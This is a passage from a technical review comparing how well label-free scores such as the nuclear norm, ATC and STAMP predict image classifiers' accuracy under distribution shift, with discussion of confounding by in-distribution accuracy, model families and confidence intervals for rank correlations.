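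However, TIMM's networks were also trained with varied recipes. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) describes a training procedure for the library that uses mixup and CutMix. It also replaces the usual loss with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If mixed recipes destroy the nuclear norm's correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy in one library, they should weaken it at least somewhat in the other.

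Simpler scores seem to correlate less well with accuracy in the pool of Deng and colleagues. On ImageNet-V2, average confidence has a $\rho$ of 0.709, negative entropy 0.400 and average energy −0.230, while the nuclear norm still reaches 0.939. An explanation based on training recipes would have to account for why the nuclear norm still works with the mix of recipes in TIMM but not with the one in Torchvision. Perhaps this is because confidence and accuracy move in such clearly opposite directions between Torchvision's old and new weights.

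Nobody has published the test that would settle this, though it would be simple to run because both versions of each of the 24 architectures are public. A researcher could compute the nuclear norm for both versions and count how often the more accurate one scores higher. If the older version usually scores higher, the recipe explanation is right for this pool.

### Vision-language models

ODP-Bench's ImageNet pool has no vision-language models, but they make up a third of Deng and colleagues' ImageNet pool. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) assembled an earlier version of that pool, with 173 TIMM networks and 89 vision-language models, in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*. They plotted accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy under shift and found that the vision-language models follow different lines from the TIMM networks, and not always the same line as each other.

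This affects how well in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy. In their pool, its $\rho$ is 0.954 on ImageNet-V2, which imitates the original data collection, but 0.619 on ObjectNet, 0.505 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.452 on ImageNet-R. The nuclear norm's $\rho$ of 0.942 on ImageNet-R in the later pool is therefore hard to explain as merely reflecting in-distribution accuracy.

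Vision-language models could raise a correlation by widening the spread of accuracies on drawings and other unusual images. They could also raise it by having higher scores and higher accuracy as a group, even if the score didn't track accuracy within either group. Deng and colleagues plot the two groups separately for ImageNet-R and report that the nuclear norm and COT follow accuracy in both, while MaNo and class entropy do worse, especially among the ordinary networks. This is some evidence that the vision-language models did not create the nuclear norm's high correlation, but the tables give that correlation only for the combined pool. Recomputing it for the 180 TIMM networks alone would show whether it stays high without the vision-language models.

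The 2024 and 2025 papers are not independent confirmations, because their ImageNet pools differ by only eight models. The scores tested in both papers also have almost identical correlations. For example, ATC has a $\rho$ of 0.950 on ImageNet-R in both.

### Differences in procedure

Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers computed the scores and accuracies. DoC is the clearest candidate, because Deng and colleagues include in-distribution accuracy in the formula and ODP-Bench's description does not. This term matters a lot on a mild shift, because models that are more accurate on the original data are usually more accurate on the new data too. In the pool of Tu and colleagues, in-distribution accuracy alone has a $\rho$ of 0.983 on CIFAR-10.2. Omitting it could explain much of the gap between 0.423 and 0.969 for DoC on CIFAR-10.1, but only inspecting the code could confirm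 this. It can't explain the nuclear norm's gap on the same test set, because that score doesn't include in-distribution accuracy.

The test images sometimes differ too. ODP-Bench uses all three versions of ImageNet-V2, and Tu and colleagues appear to use one. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A contain only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so researchers have to decide whether to remove the other 800 columns from the prediction matrix before computing a score. Neither difference is likely to explain the nuclear norm's gap on ImageNet-V2, because that test set has all 1,000 classes and ATC's nearly identical results suggest that the choice of version matters little.

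Two groups of values in the tables by Deng and colleagues may be wrong. Four of their 12 scores each have the same $\rho$ to three decimal places on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which is very unlikely for two different collections of photographs, so one row may partly repeat the other. On Camelyon17, their tables give ATC a $\rho$ of 0.111, while the 2024 paper gives −0.111 for what seems to be the same set of 45 models. One sign is probably wrong, although ATC fails on this test set either way.

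On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs in 182 classes, ODP-Bench tests how well the scores predict accuracy. Deng and colleagues instead use macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with all classes weighted equally. The two measures can differ widely. If a test set had 90 pictures of empty scenery and ten of foxes, a model that labeled every picture as empty would have an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of only about 47%.

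| Model | Empty pictures correct | Fox pictures correct | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Nuclear norm, if fully confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, labels everything "empty" | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| B | 80 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 88% | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Model A is better by accuracy and model B by macro-F1. The nuclear norm favours B because B uses both classes, so its ranking agrees with macro-F1 but not with accuracy. This may partly explain why its $\rho$ on iWildCam is 0.103 in one study and 0.876 in the other. It cannot be the full explanation, because MaNo, which does not reward variety, rises even more, from 0.023 to 0.931. Deng and colleagues also varied the learning rate among their 66 iWildCam models, which probably produced some poor ones and widened the spread.

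Deng, Gould and Zheng, three of the 2025 study's authors, also helped to propose the nuclear norm in 2023. The study concludes that the nuclear norm is the most robust score, with an average $\rho$ of 0.883 compared with 0.760 for ATC. But ATC has the higher correlation on seven of the 13 test sets, and its average is lower mainly because its correlation drops sharply on two of them, Camelyon17 and a version of CIFAR-10 with heavy noise. There is no sign that the study handicapped the competing scores, since ATC and DoC also do far better in its tables than in ODP-Bench. Running one group's code on both ImageNet pools would separate the effect of the models from that of the procedure.

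### Changing the training method on PACS

Comparing two published studies leaves many differences tangled together. Yu and colleagues also ran experiments on PACS that change one feature of the pool at a time. In the first, they trained the models with four methods meant to improve accuracy under shift and compared each pool with one from standard training:

- RSC suppresses the features on which a network relies most, so that it learns to use others.
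- Mixup is the blending method described above.
- SWAD averages the network's weights over many steps of training.
- CORAL makes the statistics of a network's features similar across the training domains.

The table gives $\rho$ for six of the scores. The last column averages nine predictors, again without meta-distribution energy.

| Training method | ATC | Nuclear norm | MaNo | Agreement | COT | COTT | Average of nine |
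|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.708 | 0.769 | 0.489 | 0.909 | 0.498 | 0.636 | 0.70 |
| RSC | 0.744 | 0.762 | 0.788 | 0.893 | 0.534 | 0.785 | 0.74 |
| Mixup | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.610 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.76 |
| SWAD | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.589 | 0.856 | 0.605 | 0.704 | 0.70 |
| CORAL | 0.740 | 0.719 | 0.460 | 0.885 | 0.599 | 0.770 | 0.70 |

The averages hardly move, but some individual scores change a lot. MaNo rises from 0.489 with standard training to 0.788 with RSC, and COT rises from 0.498 to 0.804 with mixup. A comparison based on standard training would put the nuclear norm far ahead of both, but MaNo is slightly better than the nuclear norm with RSC, as is COT with mixup.

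Yu and colleagues suggest that these training methods make prediction easier by narrowing the gap between accuracy on the training and test domains. They don't report the accuracies needed to check this. SWAD and CORAL also bring almost no improvement on average.

In the mixup row, where every model in the pool uses mixup, the nuclear norm does about as well as with standard training. Softer confidence therefore does no harm here as long as all the models share it. If training recipes explain the poor Torchvision results on ImageNet, the cause must be the mixture of recipes within one pool.

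Training method may also explain ATC's unusual result on DomainNet, one of the few cases where ODP-Bench has the higher value. Tu and colleagues' DomainNet models came from nine domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled images from the new domain during training. These methods can improve accuracy on the new domain without improving it on the old one. In that pool, $\rho$ was only 0.350 for in-distribution accuracy and 0.513 for ATC, and Tu and colleagues attribute both low values to this effect.

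### Changing the pretraining and the architecture

The networks for PACS start from weights already trained on a larger dataset. Yu and colleagues compared weights from three pretraining methods: supervised pretraining, which uses labelled images; MoCo, which uses no labels and trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image; and CLIP, which trains a network to match images with captions. For ATC, neighbourhood invariance and COTT, $\rho$ was lowest with supervised weights, higher with MoCo and highest with CLIP. For agreement, $\rho$ was highest with supervised weights.

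The proposed explanation is that MoCo and CLIP do not learn directly from class labels, so networks that start from them become less overconfident. This is plausible for scores based on confidence, but the experiment did not test whether these networks were better calibrated. Neighbourhood invariance also improved, although it does not use the size of the confidence.

To test the effect of architecture, Yu and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-B/16, a larger transformer. Most of the scores did worse on the transformers, and ATC was the exception. They conclude that larger models are generally harder to predict, but this comparison is weak evidence for that because the two architectures differ in kind as well as size.

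Splitting the pool also changes what each correlation measures. Restricting it to one set of starting weights leaves ten models per split, five of each architecture. If one architecture is always better, a score that ranks the two architectures correctly but orders the five models within each at random has an expected $\rho$ of 0.76. Restricting the pool to one architecture leaves 15 models, five from each set of starting weights. If the accuracies of these three groups did not overlap, a score that ranked the groups correctly but ordered the models within each at random would have an expected $\rho$ of 0.89. A change in $\rho$ between these small pools may therefore reflect whether the score ranks two or three groups correctly.

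### Why earlier papers reported values above 0.95

Yu and colleagues contrast their own mixed pools with single-architecture papers, including the 2023 paper on the nuclear norm and the paper on meta-distribution energy. In both, each of the high correlation values comes from testing one trained network on many corrupted test sets, so the architecture never varies.

This design helps a score in two ways. Corruption at five severities produces a very wide range of accuracies, and the network's training recipe and typical confidence are the same at every point. Average energy shows how much the second advantage can matter. Its $R^2$ for single networks across test sets averages 0.795 in the study by Deng and colleagues, but its $\rho$ across networks on ImageNet-V2 is −0.230. Energy depends on the size of the logits. Tu and colleagues found no clear correlation when they tried a logit-based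 version of their own score, and they suspect that different models' logits have very different ranges.

A pool of models with one architecture can also produce a high $\rho$. Tu and colleagues saved copies of four CIFAR-10 networks every ten epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, and tested the copies on CINIC-10. Their score measures how often a model's probabilities fall on the same pairs of classes and compares this pattern with an ideal one that has no confusion between classes. Its $\rho$ was above 0.93 for each of the four networks and 0.821 across 65 finished networks on the same images. The saved copies of one network share a training recipe and presumably range from barely trained to fully trained.

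A shared architecture alone does not produce a high correlation. Five fully trained copies of a network that differ only in their random seed would usually have nearly equal accuracies, and this range restriction would lower the correlation. High correlations from a single architecture support using the score to choose a checkpoint during training, or to monitor one network, more than they support using it to choose between a ResNet and a transformer.

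### Which models the researchers leave out

Every pool also depends on rules for excluding models. Yu and colleagues started with the 115 sets of weights in Torchvision. They dropped five that did not fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and one that has no classification layer. Large networks are often the most accurate, and the five included the three best in the library, all above 88% on ImageNet. The exclusions barely change the spread of accuracies, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points instead of 6.2, so they probably have little effect on the correlations. However, the correlations do not show whether a score would have identified the library's best network.

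Mahbub and Biswas excluded ImageNet models whose fitted temperature exceeded 3. A model's logits are divided by this temperature to make its confidence match its accuracy. The excluded models had broken classification layers and accuracies of 0.2% or less. The highest temperature they kept was 1.37 and the lowest they excluded was 5.76, so any cut-off between those values would have left the same 27 models. They are therefore unlikely to have chosen the cut-off to improve the result. However, the correlation of 0.984 on ObjectNet applies only to working models, and checking for broken ones requires labelled in-distribution data.

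Excluding outdated models would have a larger effect. Four of Torchvision's networks (AlexNet, two versions of SqueezeNet and the smallest ShuffleNet) score below 61% on ImageNet, and few people would now consider using them. Removing them leaves 105 models and lowers the standard deviation of accuracy from 6.1 to 4.8 points. A Pearson correlation of 0.75 would then fall to about 0.67, according to the formula for range restriction. Spearman's $\rho$ would probably change less.

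## Studies that hold in-distribution accuracy or model family fixed

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy often have higher OOD accuracy too, so a score can track OOD accuracy without containing any information about the new data. This makes a high correlation across models hard to interpret.

In-distribution accuracy is then a confounder, a third quantity that is related to both the score and OOD accuracy and creates a correlation between them. Let $s$ be the score, $a$ the OOD accuracy and $d$ the in-distribution accuracy. If $s$ and $a$ both follow $d$ along a straight line and have nothing else in common, their correlation is

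$$r_{sa}=r_{sd}\,r_{da}$$

If a score correlates at 0.95 with in-distribution accuracy, and in-distribution accuracy correlates at 0.95 with OOD accuracy, the score will correlate at about 0.90 with OOD accuracy even if it has no other relation to it. In-distribution accuracy is then the better predictor, and developers usually know it already. This problem does not arise in studies that fix the model, because a single model has a single in-distribution accuracy.

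### Accuracy-on-the-line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy, with both on the probit scale. For many pairs of datasets, the points formed an almost perfect line. $R^2$ was 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2, 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for the satellite images of FMoW.

Training a model for longer, on less data or with other settings moved it along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. Even old methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as neural networks. On test sets like these, any score that reflects in-distribution accuracy will rank models well by out-of-distribution accuracy.

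Other test sets had no such line. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The linear relationship was also much weaker for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise.

### From agreement to an accuracy estimate

Someone who knows the slope and intercept of the line can convert in-distribution accuracy into OOD accuracy, but fitting the line requires labels for the OOD data. Baek and colleagues found that the line can be estimated from the agreement between pairs of neural networks, which can be measured without labels. When they plotted agreement on OOD data against agreement on in-distribution data, the points also formed a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy.

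Their simpler method, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled in-distribution data, and the agreement of every pair of models on both the familiar and the new data.
2. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line with slope $w$ and intercept $b$.
3. Apply this line to each model's in-distribution accuracy:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\text{new}}=\Phi\left(w\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ID}})+b\right)$$

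On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy, it gives an estimate of 81.4%, while the line fitted to true accuracies gives 80.6%. The two lines differ more on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line gives 80.2% for the same model and the accuracy line gives 75.7%.

A second method, ALine-D, also uses how often each particular model agrees with the others on the new data. Let $A_i$ and $D_i$ be the probits of model $i$'s OOD and in-distribution accuracy, and let $G^{\text{new}}_{ij}$ and $G^{\text{ID}}_{ij}$ be the probits of its agreement with model $j$. If accuracy and agreement share a line, the intercept cancels:

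$$\frac{A_i+A_j}{2}=G^{\text{new}}_{ij}+w\left(\frac{D_i+D_j}{2}-G^{\text{ID}}_{ij}\right)$$

The right-hand side, written $m_{ij}$, can be measured without new labels. With three models, $A_1=m_{12}+m_{13}-m_{23}$, and with more models the method finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations.

On datasets where the linear trends held, ALine-D had a mean absolute error of at most about 2 percentage points, except on CIFAR-10.2, where it was 3.9. On Camelyon17 and the iWildCam wildlife photographs, where the trends did not hold, its error was about 5 points, compared with 12 for average thresholded confidence (ATC).

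If the slope is positive, ALine-S ranks the models in exactly the order of their in-distribution accuracies, so its $\rho$ on any test set equals that of in-distribution accuracy, however good its estimates are. Only ALine-D can change the order and therefore affect which model is chosen.

### When the lines fail

In experiments by Baek and colleagues, the linear trends in accuracy and agreement broke down on the same datasets, so users are supposed to be able to tell from agreement when accuracy-on-the-line fails. This pattern held only for neural networks, though, and *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a further exception. When the training data contained a spurious correlation, both relationships curved and agreement lay above accuracy, so estimates based on agreement would be too high.

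The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on handwritten digits with misleading colours and some wrong labels. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower out-of-distribution accuracy when many were. The reversal depended on the models fitting the wrong labels, and stopping training early prevented it.

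Wenzel and colleagues never saw such a reversal in their 172 pairs of datasets, possibly because accuracy over a whole test set can hide it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, recorded which test examples each of hundreds or thousands of models got right. They then searched for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

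| Test set | Correlation on the whole set | Correlation on the subset | Size of the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.86 | −0.60 | 55,000 images, 77% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 0.89 | −0.77 | up to 1,000 images, 16% |

The correlations are Pearson's $r$ after probit scaling. The images that models most often got wrong gave correlations near zero, so the subsets were not just collections of hard images. They were easier to find in some datasets than in others. On PACS, a correlation of −0.3 or lower appeared only in subsets of up to 6% of the images.

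The results show that a correlation can be high on a whole test set even when the ranking of models is reversed on most of its images. A score that only follows in-distribution accuracy would rank the models wrongly on those images. Because the search looked for negative correlations, the results do not show that a real hospital would have patients like those in the subset. Vision-language models, tested without training on the datasets, did not show the reversal, but both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were new to them unless they had already seen them in training.

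Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, found that most of the popular OOD datasets they examined still show accuracy-on-the-line. They argue that such datasets cannot be used to tell whether a model relies on spurious features. These datasets are also weak tests of a performance predictor, because in-distribution accuracy already ranks models well by OOD accuracy.

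### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures the association that remains after accounting for the confounder:

$$r_{sa\cdot d}=\frac{r_{sa}-r_{sd}\,r_{da}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sd}^2)(1-r_{da}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that in-distribution accuracy alone would produce. In the example with two correlations of 0.95, the numerator is zero. Researchers often replace each $r$ with Spearman's $\rho$, which adjusts the ranks instead of the values.

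This adjustment removes only relationships that are linear in the ranks. For example, *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), a study of language models that answer by majority vote, compares how often two models disagree and how often both are wrong. When average accuracy is held fixed, each measure determines the other exactly, so their correlations with the benefit of voting should be equal in size and opposite in sign. After the rank adjustment, they were 0.292 and −0.432.

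For each pair of datasets, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict their fine-tuned networks' OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, then correlated the prediction errors with other measures. Accuracy on corrupted images had a high raw correlation with OOD accuracy but added little to what in-distribution accuracy already predicted. Resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to fool a model, added nothing. Accuracy on other labelled OOD datasets still helped, and it predicted OOD accuracy better than in-distribution accuracy did.

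### Beating the in-distribution baseline

A simpler check is to compare a score's $\rho$ with that of in-distribution accuracy on the same models. If the score wins, its partial correlation cannot be zero. Whatever the correlation between the two predictors, the formula implies

$$r_{sa\cdot d}\ge\sqrt{\frac{r_{sa}^2-r_{da}^2}{1-r_{da}^2}}\qquad\text{if } r_{sa}>r_{da}\ge 0$$

This can be applied to two ImageNet pools. Tu and colleagues published $\rho$ for in-distribution accuracy on one, and Deng and colleagues published $\rho$ for the scores on the other. The pools differ only slightly, but this makes the lower limits in the table approximate.

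| Test set | In-distribution accuracy | Nuclear norm | Its partial correlation | ATC | Its partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.954 | 0.939 | no lower limit | 0.994 | at least 0.93 |
| ObjectNet | 0.619 | 0.952 | at least 0.92 | 0.962 | at least 0.94 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.505 | 0.975 | at least 0.97 | 0.981 | at least 0.97 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.452 | 0.942 | at least 0.93 | 0.950 | at least 0.94 |

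The nuclear norm's 0.939 on ImageNet-V2 is high, but ranking the models by their ordinary ImageNet accuracy does better. That baseline is weak on ImageNet-R, partly because the pool includes vision-language models, so it would probably be stronger for a user choosing only among ordinary networks.

A score can lose to the baseline and still add information, as the results for STAMP show.

### STAMP on chest X-rays and ImageNet

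Mahbub and Biswas compared STAMP, which uses only images from the original source, with their 44 chest X-ray models' AUROC on the original NIH data, averaged over diseases. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a disease a higher value than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On the Vietnamese X-rays of VinDr-CXR, STAMP has a raw $\rho$ of 0.855 and a partial correlation of 0.545 after controlling for source AUROC. Controlling for the number of parameters as well lowers this only to 0.536. These figures imply that the correlation between STAMP and source AUROC is about 0.80. We can use that value to calculate the partial correlations for the other three test sets and estimate how well the average of the two rankings would predict performance.

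| Test set | Source AUROC | STAMP | STAMP's partial correlation | Average of both rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.861 | 0.855 | 0.545 | 0.90 |
| CheXpert | 0.869 | 0.851 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| RSNA | 0.291 | 0.311 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Source AUROC is the better predictor on three of the four test sets, and its average $\rho$ is 0.727 compared with 0.715 for STAMP. The paper calls STAMP the best source-only method because it treats source AUROC as a labelled reference rather than a competing method. But those labels belong to the original data, which the models' developers normally have. STAMP is more useful as an addition to source AUROC, since averaging the two rankings should beat either one alone on all four test sets.

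Mahbub and Biswas see the partial correlation as evidence of a genuine OOD signal. It may have a simpler explanation. Suppose that a score, in-distribution accuracy and OOD accuracy all reflect one general quality of a model, each with its own unrelated quirks, and that every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The partial correlation is then

$$\frac{0.9-0.81}{1-0.81}\approx 0.47$$

although the score contains nothing specific to the new data. It helps because two imperfect measures of general quality are better than one. The three correlations for VinDr-CXR fit this account too.

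The paper also correlates STAMP with how far each model lies above or below the line that predicts OOD performance from source AUROC. For VinDr-CXR, the main text reports a correlation of 0.411 and the appendix reports 0.702, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both are positive, so models with high STAMP scores tend to lie above the line, but the strength of the effect is unclear.

For the 27 ImageNet models, the recalibrated version of STAMP gave the following results. The last column controls for ImageNet accuracy.

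| Test set | $\rho$ | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Dollar Street (household objects from different countries and incomes) | 0.940 | 0.804 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.928 | 0.755 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.911 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.905 | 0.662 |

These partial correlations are higher than those on X-rays. For ObjectNet, the text also gives 0.935. On Dollar Street, STAMP only slightly beats the baseline of ImageNet accuracy alone, which reaches 0.902. The paper predicts that the partial correlation will grow with the size of the shift, and cites the order of the test sets as support. But a figure caption describes the same values as falling with severity. The order supports neither claim without a separate measure of each shift's size.

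### Differences between model families

Controlling for in-distribution accuracy does not remove every difference between groups of models. In Simpson's paradox, a relationship between two variables appears, disappears or reverses when separate groups are combined. This can happen in a pool of models if one family has both higher scores and higher accuracies than another.

The X-ray pool has such a division, between 31 models trained in full on the X-ray labels and 12 others, mostly general-purpose networks with a new final layer. Each of the 31 has a higher STAMP score than any of the 12, and the paper reports the same separation in performance on VinDr-CXR. Even if STAMP ordered the models within each group at random, this separation would give it an expected $\rho$ of 0.60.

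The measured value of 0.855 is well above that. Among the 31 supervised models alone, STAMP has a $\rho$ of 0.820 on a test set that the paper does not name. This is good evidence that the division into groups does not create the whole correlation. General quality could still be the cause, because supervised models also differ in source AUROC.

Another check varied the training method while holding the architecture nearly fixed. On VinDr-CXR, STAMP perfectly ranked a handful of models based on the same kind of transformer. This suggests that STAMP detects differences in training method, but it is little evidence of how well STAMP would choose among models trained the same way.

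One of the paper's secondary measures, sensitivity, illustrates the paradox better. Mahbub and Biswas estimated how much each model's outputs can change when the input changes slightly, and correlated this with the STAMP score.

| Models | $\rho$ between sensitivity and STAMP |
|---|---|
| All models together | 0.545 |
| Convolutional networks | 0.236 |
| Transformers and other recent architectures | 0.182 |

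Neither of the correlations within families is statistically significant. The pooled value probably comes mostly from differences between families, as the authors say. (It equals the partial correlation above only by coincidence.) The comparisons within families give little support for the idea that changing a model's sensitivity would change its STAMP score, though someone who saw only the pooled value might conclude that it would.

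These values concern the STAMP score, not OOD accuracy, but family differences can produce a performance predictor's correlation with accuracy in the same way. Studies should therefore report $\rho$ within each family that has enough models, as well as the pooled $\rho$. The within-family values tend to be lower even for a good predictor, because of range restriction.

### Training choices as a common cause

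The groups can also come from training settings. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models with between 4 and 75 million parameters, not counting the input and output layers. They wanted to know whether a model's effective rank predicts its performance. Effective rank is computed from the matrix that turns the model's internal state into a value for each possible next token. If $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them,

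$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\right)$$

It equals the number of singular values if they are all the same size, and approaches 1 if a single one dominates.

Good models often had a high effective rank, but loss on new data followed loss on familiar data much more closely than it followed effective rank. This is partly because the training settings that raised effective rank had different effects on loss. Training on more text raised effective rank and lowered loss. Larger batches also raised effective rank, but beyond a certain size they increased loss. Keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised both. Whether a higher effective rank goes with lower or higher loss therefore depends on which setting varies most among the models being compared.

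In-distribution loss was not always a reliable baseline either. It predicted performance poorly after further training on code and, for the smallest models, after compression to lower numerical precision.

### Varying one training choice at a time

Researchers had already encountered this problem with generalisation measures, which are meant to predict the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data of the same kind. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) proposed the granulated Kendall coefficient. They compute $\tau$ within each group of models that differ in only one training choice, average the results for each choice, and then average over the choices.

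Nine invented models illustrate the effect. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Each cell gives the score and then the accuracy.

| | No dropout | Light dropout | Heavy dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow network | 0.40 / 70% | 0.42 / 69% | 0.44 / 68% |
| Medium network | 0.60 / 80% | 0.62 / 79% | 0.64 / 78% |
| Deep network | 0.80 / 90% | 0.82 / 89% | 0.84 / 88% |

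The score orders all 27 pairs of different depth correctly and all nine pairs of equal depth incorrectly, so the ordinary $\tau$ is $(27-9)/36=0.5$. The granulated coefficient is 0, the average of the $\tau$ of 1 when only depth varies and the $\tau$ of −1 when only dropout varies.

An average can still hide a setting in which a measure fails completely. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the largest sign error in any setting, where the sign error is the share of pairs that a measure orders wrongly. For the nine models, the overall sign error is 25%, but it is 100% when only dropout varies, which is the relevant figure for choosing a dropout level.

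In *Post-mortem on a Deep Learning Contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) reanalysed models from a public contest on predicting generalisation. Measures based on the size of a network's weights did well over the whole pool but could do poorly among networks of the same depth. Measures based on the distribution of the weights' singular values showed the opposite pattern.

These methods work best for performance predictors when researchers train the pool of models themselves, because they can then vary one choice and keep the others fixed. Models downloaded from a public library usually differ in several ways at once.

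### Does the cause of a good ranking matter?

Someone who has to choose a model can reasonably object to all these adjustments. If a score ranks the best model first, it does not matter to the user whether the score reflects something about the new data, general quality or a better family. The candidates may well include shallow and deep networks, or models from several families, and the raw correlation measures how well the score ranks all of them. A high partial correlation is no substitute, because a score can have one and still rank the candidates worse than in-distribution accuracy does.

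This objection justifies reporting the raw correlation, but not reporting it alone, because users also have other information. Ranking the X-ray models by source AUROC works slightly better on average than ranking them by STAMP. The ImageNet version of STAMP needs pairs of images from the same class and labelled images for recalibration, so anyone who can compute it can also compute ImageNet accuracy.

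The raw ranking matters more when in-distribution accuracy is unavailable or can't be compared fairly across models. A company may offer a model without sharing labelled test data, or the candidate models may come from different hospitals, so their in-distribution accuracies were measured on different patients. The X-ray version of STAMP needs no disease labels, so it could help in the first case if the user has repeated images of the same patients.

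The partial correlation matters most when the candidate models have similar in-distribution accuracies. On Camelyon17, two models with 95% in-distribution accuracy can differ by 45 points in accuracy at a new hospital, and a score that only reflects in-distribution accuracy cannot help choose between them.

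## How firm a correlation across a few dozen models is

Each reported ρ is an estimate from one pool of models. Another pool of the same kind would give a different value, and with 30 models the difference can be large. Yu and colleagues publish the correlations in ODP-Bench without confidence intervals, so readers have to work out the uncertainty themselves.

### Putting an interval on ρ

The usual method is Fisher's transformation. Estimates of a high correlation have a lopsided distribution because they can't exceed 1. The inverse hyperbolic tangent stretches the scale near 1, which makes the distribution roughly normal, with a spread that depends only on the number of models $n$. The 95% interval is

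$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(\rho)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For a ρ of 0.7 across 30 independent models, $\operatorname{arctanh}(0.7)$ is 0.867 and the 95% margin of error on that scale is $1.96/\sqrt{27}=0.377$. Converting the endpoints, 0.490 and 1.244, back to correlations gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.85.

A predictor that just reaches ODP-Bench's threshold of 0.7 could therefore be mediocre or very good. For the lower end of the interval to reach 0.7, the measured ρ has to be about 0.85. On the benchmark's five test sets with a single pool of 30 models, six correlations exceed 0.7, but the highest is 0.825.

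The interval is only approximate for rank correlations. Fisher's method works well for Pearson's $r$ on normally distributed data, as simulations in *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) confirmed. For Spearman's ρ, a common correction multiplies the margin by $\sqrt{1+\rho^2/2}$, which widens the interval above to 0.42–0.86. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) points out that such approximations can be inaccurate and derives variance estimates that do not assume normal data.

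The researcher can also bootstrap an interval by drawing $n$ models from the pool with replacement, recomputing ρ, repeating this thousands of times and taking the middle 95% of the results. This also needs a reasonably large pool. In simulations with count data, *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) found that bootstrap intervals for ρ came close to their stated reliability only with about 50 or more observations.

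### Models that share a configuration

All of these calculations treat the models as independent, but several ODP-Bench pools consist of six configurations, each trained with five random seeds. If the seed made no difference, such a pool would effectively contain six independent models, and the interval for a ρ of 0.7 would run from −0.26 to 0.96. If models with the same configuration were no more alike than any others, all 30 would count as independent.

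The effective number lies between these extremes. Let $I_s$ and $I_a$ be the shares of the variance in score and in accuracy that come from differences between configurations. With $m$ seeds per configuration, a rough guide is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,I_s I_a}$$

The formula assumes a score unrelated to accuracy, so it is less exact for high correlations. If both shares are 70%, the 30 models carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92. Even the lower extreme of six is an overestimate, because the six configurations share two architectures and three sets of starting weights.

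Some correlations are strong enough to be informative even if few of the models are independent. On Waterbirds, confidence optimal transport has a ρ of −0.960. With only six independent models, the interval would run from about −1.00 to −0.67, so the reversed ranking is very unlikely to be chance. The ρ of 0.825 for difference of confidences on the same test set is much less certain, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.98 under the same assumption.

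To account for the dependence, a bootstrap can draw six whole configurations with replacement, keep all five seeds of each, and recompute ρ. For models from a public library, it can draw architecture families instead. Six configurations allow only 462 different resamples, so the interval is crude. Adding configurations would improve it much more than training more seeds.

The CIFAR-10 pool allows a firmer estimate, with 19 architectures and three seeds each. For average thresholded confidence (ATC) on CIFAR-10.1, where ρ is 0.717, the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.82 if all 57 models count as independent and from 0.39 to 0.88 if only the 19 architectures count.

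### Models, test sets, images and seeds

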